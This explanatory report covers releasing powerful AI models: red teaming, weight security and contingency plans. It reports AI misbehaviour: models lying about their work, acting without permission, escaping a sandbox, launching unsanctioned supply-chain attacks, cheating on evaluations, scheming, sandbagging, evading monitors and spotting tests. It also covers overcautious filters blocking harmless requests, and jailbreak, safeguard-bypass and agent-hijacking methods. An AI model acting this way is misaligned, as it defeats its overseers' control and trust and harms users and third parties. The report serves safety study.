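# Releasing powerful AI models safely: red teaming, protection of model weights, and plans for a leaked or escaped model

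## What does releasing a general-purpose AI model involve, and what can go wrong?

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, answering scientific questions or operating a computer on someone's behalf. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company that built it use it. The company can share it privately with a few partners, post the whole model on the internet, or choose something in between. This choice largely determines what the company can still do if the model later proves dangerous. The main practices for releasing a model safely are testing it with people who try to make it do harm, guarding the file that contains it, and planning what to do if something still goes wrong.

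Developers take this care because of what models can do at the end of 2026. In June, Anthropic, a leading American developer, rated its Mythos 5 model above all but the most skilled human security experts at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By November a successor, Mythos 5.2, scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The models also improved at other work. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, the version of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic sells to the public scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the version before it. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to a criminal as to a hospital's security team, and how a developer releases it strongly affects which of them gets it.

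### Weights, servers and safeguards

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training runs the network over a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes, until they hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second, lighter stage called post-training, developers shape the raw model for use and teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

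The end product is a file. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). At one byte per weight, the file is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard disk.

Running a model costs very little compared with training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running such models costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost, but still needs computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the network) to run it. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to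 work it out from them.

Most users never have direct access to the file of weights, which is stored on servers that the developer owns or rents. They use the model through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send requests. The server runs each request through the weights and returns the answer. The developer can therefore put other software between the user and the model, and much of what prevents a public model from doing harm is in that software.

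Such protections, which stop a model from helping with harm, are generally called safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, had several layers of safeguards. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block the answer when a request or reply looks harmful. The user then gets an answer from an older model instead. Staff also reviewed past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they stop many requests that are probably harmless, and users complained.

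Only the first of these layers, the trained refusals, is in the weights. The classifiers and usage records belong to the service around the model, so anyone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere runs it without them. That person can also remove the refusals with further training.

### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Later versions of the scale have more or fewer levels. Four points on this scale cover most of the release decisions that developers of powerful models now face.

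The most cautious option is to keep the model inside the company. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission, as The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Holding a model back removes the danger from outside users, but other dangers remain, since the weights still exist on the company's machines and staff may still use the model with little outside scrutiny.

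A developer can also open the model to chosen partners. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to organisations it has vetted, mostly for defensive cybersecurity and life sciences research. Google used limited access as a stage before a wider release. On 30 September 2026, it gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). About two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was open to everyone. The interval gives testers and defenders a head start, though it is unclear how much they can do in two weeks.

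The next position is a public online service, open to anyone with an account. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Models at any of these three positions are closed models.

The widest form of release is to publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A model released this way is called open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. Developers sometimes publish the weights after launch. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later. Even with the weights, a small hospital or a criminal may lack the memory and chips to run a model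 of Kimi K3's size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this concentrates misuse of the largest open-weight models among well-resourced actors.

A developer can release the same model in two ways at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. The same is true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which score almost the same on a benchmark of scientific work (74.6% and 75.3%) because the safeguards rarely activate on those tasks.

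### Who holds the weights

The scale has one sharp break, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places at the point where weights become publicly available. Until then, the developer can update filters, watch how people use the model, close an account or shut the whole service down. It can do none of these things to copies that others hold after the weights are released.

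A developer that keeps a model closed can withdraw it and repair its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government, which had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. It then trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass, which exposed only minor and already known flaws, was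 no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Neither would have been possible with published weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Hosting sites can remove the file, which Bengio and colleagues expect to deter many casual wrongdoers. A determined one will find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. Corrections also spread poorly, because nobody has to install the improved version a developer publishes.

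People who favour open weights can cite the June episode, in which users of a closed model lost it overnight through no fault of their own. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, let organisations run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, and let developers with little money adapt it to languages and trades that large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, so the dispute is about more capable models.

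A leak is as irreversible as publication, but the developer may not have prepared for it. Before publishing a model, a developer can strip dangerous material from the training data and test how the model behaves after someone has tampered with it. One who relied on server-side filters may have done neither, and closed models are on average more capable. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because weights can leak without being stolen. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed or unreported, since copying a file leaves the original in place and a victim may have reasons to keep quiet.

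### Three ways to fail

The most familiar failure is that a person with ordinary access asks the model for help with something dangerous and gets it, perhaps by using a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. As CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this response depended on Anthropic running the service itself.

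Red teaming addresses this failure by having people or programs act as an adversary to find out what a model can be made to do or how a defence fails. Before Fable 5 came out, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. The narrower bypass that led to the June order surfaced within three days of release. Anthropic says it suspects no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so red teaming is better understood as a way to make abuse rare and difficult than as a way to rule it out.

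The weights can also get out through theft by an outsider, through an employee or through carelessness. RAND grades the security that protects them on five levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The third failure is that a model acts outside its developer's control, which can happen even if nobody intends harm. Mild forms have already occurred. GPT-6.1 Astra took steps that its users had not approved, and in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of a sealed environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The extreme form is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the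 abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas.

Developers need contingency plans for this failure and for a leak that has already happened. The plans should cover who decides to shut a model down, how staff would notice trouble, whom they would tell and how fast. Improvising goes badly, as it did when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026 and the company told Australia in September, by an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI has since apologised for how it handled the matter.

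None of the three practices works well alone. If a developer's red team attacks only the finished product, filters included, and finds little, that is good news about misuse through the product. But it is almost no evidence about the harm a theft could do, because the thief will run the model without the filters. To learn how much harm a leak could do, the red team has to test the model with its safeguards off and make a serious effort to bring out its full capabilities. If the team finds no seriously dangerous capabilities, a stolen copy is mainly a commercial loss. A model that could help build a weapon needs far stronger security, so an error in the test leads the developer to choose the wrong level of protection.

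Safeguards on a server, in turn, depend on the security of the weights, because such safeguards protect the public only while the model runs nowhere else. The work on Fable 5's classifiers therefore assumed that nobody would steal the weights. Anyone who did would also have the model behind Mythos 5. Even perfect security would leave a gap, because a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers. This method, called distillation, copies some of the closed model's ability without access to its weights.

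Contingency plans depend on the results of both red teaming and the protection of model weights. While the only copies are on the developer's machines, the developer can plan to switch the model off. After a leak, it can only warn the people at risk and help them prepare, which requires knowing what the model can do. A model that copied its own weights to outside computers (self-exfiltration) would also cause a leak, so some of the barriers against theft also help contain the model.

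Many developers now combine these practices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy made up of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold for a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the developer must take measures it chose in advance, such as adding safeguards, tightening security or not releasing the model.

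## How does red teaming work before a release, and how much does it show?

Red teams supply many of the test results that a frontier safety framework depends on. They separately test what the model can do with its safeguards off and how hard those safeguards are to defeat. An easily jailbroken model is not much of a worry if it is poor at hacking, but one that is very good at hacking needs properly tested safeguards.

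In spring 2026, outsiders had good evidence about the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not about its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that it was one of the strongest models the institute had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final version of the safeguards. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

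### An exercise from start to finish

A red team begins with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. The threat model determines which answers count as dangerous. For example, a beginner who wants to make a pathogen needs patient explanations and help with mistakes, most of which would be useless to an expert. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons.

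Testers then need access to the model before launch, and usually to more than one version. For o3, a model from 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Testers want a version that does not refuse when they measure what a model can do, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. OpenAI has described UK AISI running cyberattack simulations on its models with the cyber classifiers disabled for this reason. Testers measure the safeguards by attacking the complete product, including its filters.

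Testers can attack a model faster when the developer gives them inside information. When UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI supplied internal policy documents, prototypes and model variants with some protections removed, as TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported. The testers could also read the monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out before reaching a verdict. Criminals would have none of this access, but there are many more of them and they have as long as they like after the launch, so the extra access partly makes up for the testers' shortage of time.

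Testers next try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model does much better on a hard task when it has software tools, several attempts and more computing power than when it has to answer at once. Computing power costs money, so standard tests cap it. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the best models appear to be improving. An attacker with a bigger budget than the testers could therefore get more out of a model than they did. Testers may also fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing requests, which matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights.

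Most serious red-teaming exercises use both people and programs to attack the safeguards. Human experts know what a useful answer would look like and can change their approach when a model partly complies. Programs try thousands of variations of an attack, keep the ones that come closest to working, and vary those again.

Specialists, or a second model using a marking scheme, then check whether the answers are correct and useful, because a model that has stopped refusing may still produce confident nonsense. The most serious finding about safeguards is a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, distinguishes this from getting a model to say one toxic thing, because a universal jailbreak keeps producing accurate information through the many exchanges that a harmful project takes.

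In tests of ability, evaluators need to check how the model got its score. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer without solving the task has not shown that it could solve it, although the cheating is itself worth knowing about. To catch this, evaluators have to read the record of what the model did. These records are long, and the institute has released a tool called Transect to help people follow them.

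The developer fixes what the testers found, and the testers try again. During the 2025 work, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the two met weekly. OpenAI retrained models, changed how it enforced its policies and made engineering changes in response. A fix that blocks one phrasing may leave others open, so a retest is needed to show that it worked. UK AISI could not complete this step for GPT-5.5.

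At launch the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and its test results. The developer writes the card and decides how much of the outside testers' work to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

### What the attacks have found

Safeguards have become harder to beat. Over the two years of tests behind UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. The team still found some way past every system it tested. In spring 2026 it took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Safeguards that take specialists six hours to beat would stop most casual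 users but not a well-funded criminal group.

Attackers may not always need specialists to jailbreak the best-defended systems. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against these systems. If criminals build something similar, they can replace some of the specialists' skill with computing power, which is much easier to buy.

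Davies reports only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. The R² is 0.097, meaning that differences in ability account for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards, which would also explain why protection varies so much between companies.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two new flaws in the software but at first thought they were useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers that the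 agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A conventional security test might well have dismissed them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a much larger public competition that year, in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks worked, or roughly 3%, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. This is consistent with the 3% rate, since a hundred independent attempts at that rate will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

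Anthropic tested one defence in more depth, its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, and nobody did. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a lighter version and ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against it. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time on the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time on the protected one. The new filters raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing needed by about 24%.

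In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants cleared all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In 2026 Fable 5's classifiers held up in testing, but a narrow bypass defeated them soon after release. In both cases the filters made successful attacks much rarer, but the first testers' clean result did not hold once a larger public could try.

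### What a clean result is worth

If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the probability of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.3%. Higher success rates would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. In general, *n* failures and no successes give an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*.

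If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000). A test with no successful attacks can't rule this out, though the true rate could also be far lower, or zero. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the red team would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

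Real attacks differ from this statistical model in ways that mostly favour the attacker. If the 1,000 attempts were variations on ten ideas, they count as closer to ten attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Attackers also learn from near misses, so their success rate rises as they work. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, other people need only one try to use it.

The developer of a closed model can limit how many tries an attacker gets. If it closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 0.3% chance per request has only about a 3% chance of getting through. Attackers can open new accounts, so the real protection is weaker, but monitoring still adds a lot to a good but imperfect filter. A red team with unlimited attempts therefore tests the filter more harshly than most attackers can.

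### Short tests, and models that recognise them

Testers often have little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had less time with o3 than with earlier OpenAI models. METR expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, initially got two days at the company to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that later visits brought the total to six days. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

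One remedy is to test models on a schedule that doesn't depend on launch dates. In early 2026 several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the exercise was designed to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was due. Testing early checkpoints also gives testers more time, though the developer may change the model a good deal before launch.

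Some failures appear only after long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. The company's existing tests had caught none of these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, and then restored limited access. OpenAI sees this as support for releasing models in stages. That seems right, but a staged release also makes the first users part of the test.

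Red teams increasingly examine what a model does on its own initiative as well as what users can make it do. In simulations that UK AISI ran in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such tests are informative only if the model would act the same way in real use. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

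An AI agent can learn a lot about its testers from the test environment. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, researchers placed an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

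A good test result is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. In 2025 OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden aims, on a way to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. They then counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising evaluations, so an unknown part of the drop may have come from models behaving well because they recognised they were being tested.

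Testers can check a model's chain of thought, where it may write that it suspects a test. This works only while models reason in readable text, and it may be getting harder. Safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in readable text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Testers can also examine what models did during ordinary work inside the company, where the models have less reason to suspect a test.

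A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. A safety margin offers some protection even when detection fails. The developer sets the threshold for extra safeguards well below the level of ability it considers dangerous, so a dangerous model still triggers them if its ability is moderately underestimated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly.

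Safety margins don't protect against a danger that nobody thought to test for. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Open-ended red teaming, in which experts explore a model without a fixed list of questions, is the obvious way to look for other risks. Its results are harder to turn into a threshold, which may be why so few developers promise it.

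### Who chooses the testers

Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model, which gives the developer influence over them even if it doesn't pay them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and tokens (free use of the models), according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also tested some models after release without the company's involvement, including two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Testing this way avoids dependence on the developer but happens too late to affect the launch.

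Commercial testers have a more direct interest. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security for the money. Specifications for top-tier red teaming came second. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. The ranking may still be right, because a developer can call almost any test a red-teaming exercise, and a common standard would help outsiders tell a weak one from a strong one.

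Competing companies can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreak tests aimed at their trained-in safeguards. A competitor has the skill for this work and no reason to be lenient, but it also has good reason to want the other company's secrets, which limits how much access either side will give.

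In autumn 2026 both companies began bringing outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The assessors are supposed to see this material and report their conclusions.

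Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other assessors get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

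In a separate study, the nonprofit METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

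Anthropic let METR publish these criticisms, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also lists what METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious concern, since facts that show how risky a research programme is may also show how to copy it. Without this evidence, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR was willing to disagree with the company in public, but it is much weaker than evidence that other researchers can examine.

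In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but the four organisations involved have much narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
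| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some of them |

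Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December, and OpenAI had to approve each member of its team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will see at least one of them. Its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may tell the public which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

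Assessors' access to staff is also disputed. According to terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx objects to these limits because employees tell an assessor where to look. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements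 over time.

Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices and the investigations are worth having, but points out that none of the assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, which Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027, may come closer to doing this. OpenAI says the follow-up would include information on how test results affect the decision to release a model.

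## How do developers decide who gets access to a risky model?

Once the test results are in, someone at the company has to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in the company's frontier safety framework and whether the safeguards are good enough for that level. If they are not, the company can still give a few chosen users access.

### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic and OpenAI define different thresholds for models that could help a beginner with biological or chemical weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's threshold, as quoted by ailabwatch in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers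 a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. As written, a model should reach OpenAI's threshold first, because OpenAI does not require that the novice also be able to deploy the weapon.

The fixed date in OpenAI's definition matters because a developer that compared each new model with those already on the market could always argue that the new one added little, while the total risk would gradually rise. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, 2023, for a higher threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-funded team create a new kind of weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need.

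Neither company defines "significantly" or "meaningful" numerically, so two careful teams could interpret the same results differently. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer must apply a set of safeguards. For the threshold on helping beginners, Anthropic commits to filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, continued red teaming, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, as The Decoder reported, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

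Anthropic makes a weaker commitment at its higher biological threshold. It thinks every developer should be able to argue that even a well-funded group could not reliably jailbreak the model or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, which would probably require security at about SL4. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard itself, but promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers.

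At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. They work from a risk report that the company's experts draft and colleagues criticise. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, hear about the decision afterwards. Both must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same risk. This extra check seems sensible, since almost any developer could make that argument at almost any time.

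Few developers are this specific. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, only Anthropic's described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and many did not make clear who had the final say. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for big steps like pausing development. Anthropic's scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

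### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI applied its Critical level for the first time in summer 2026. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

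Astra then got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws during the test that nobody had reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

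OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provided further protection. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this included work unrelated to cybersecurity.

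Some of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found that Astra complied with security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in UK AISI's simulations it made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The framework slowed OpenAI down and made it explain itself publicly. But OpenAI judged both the danger and its own remedy, and the framework gave no outsider the power to veto its decisions.

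Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. The change log gives no sign of a cyber threshold in the versions from earlier in 2026 either. So when Anthropic held back a model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, it was apparently using judgment rather than a written rule.

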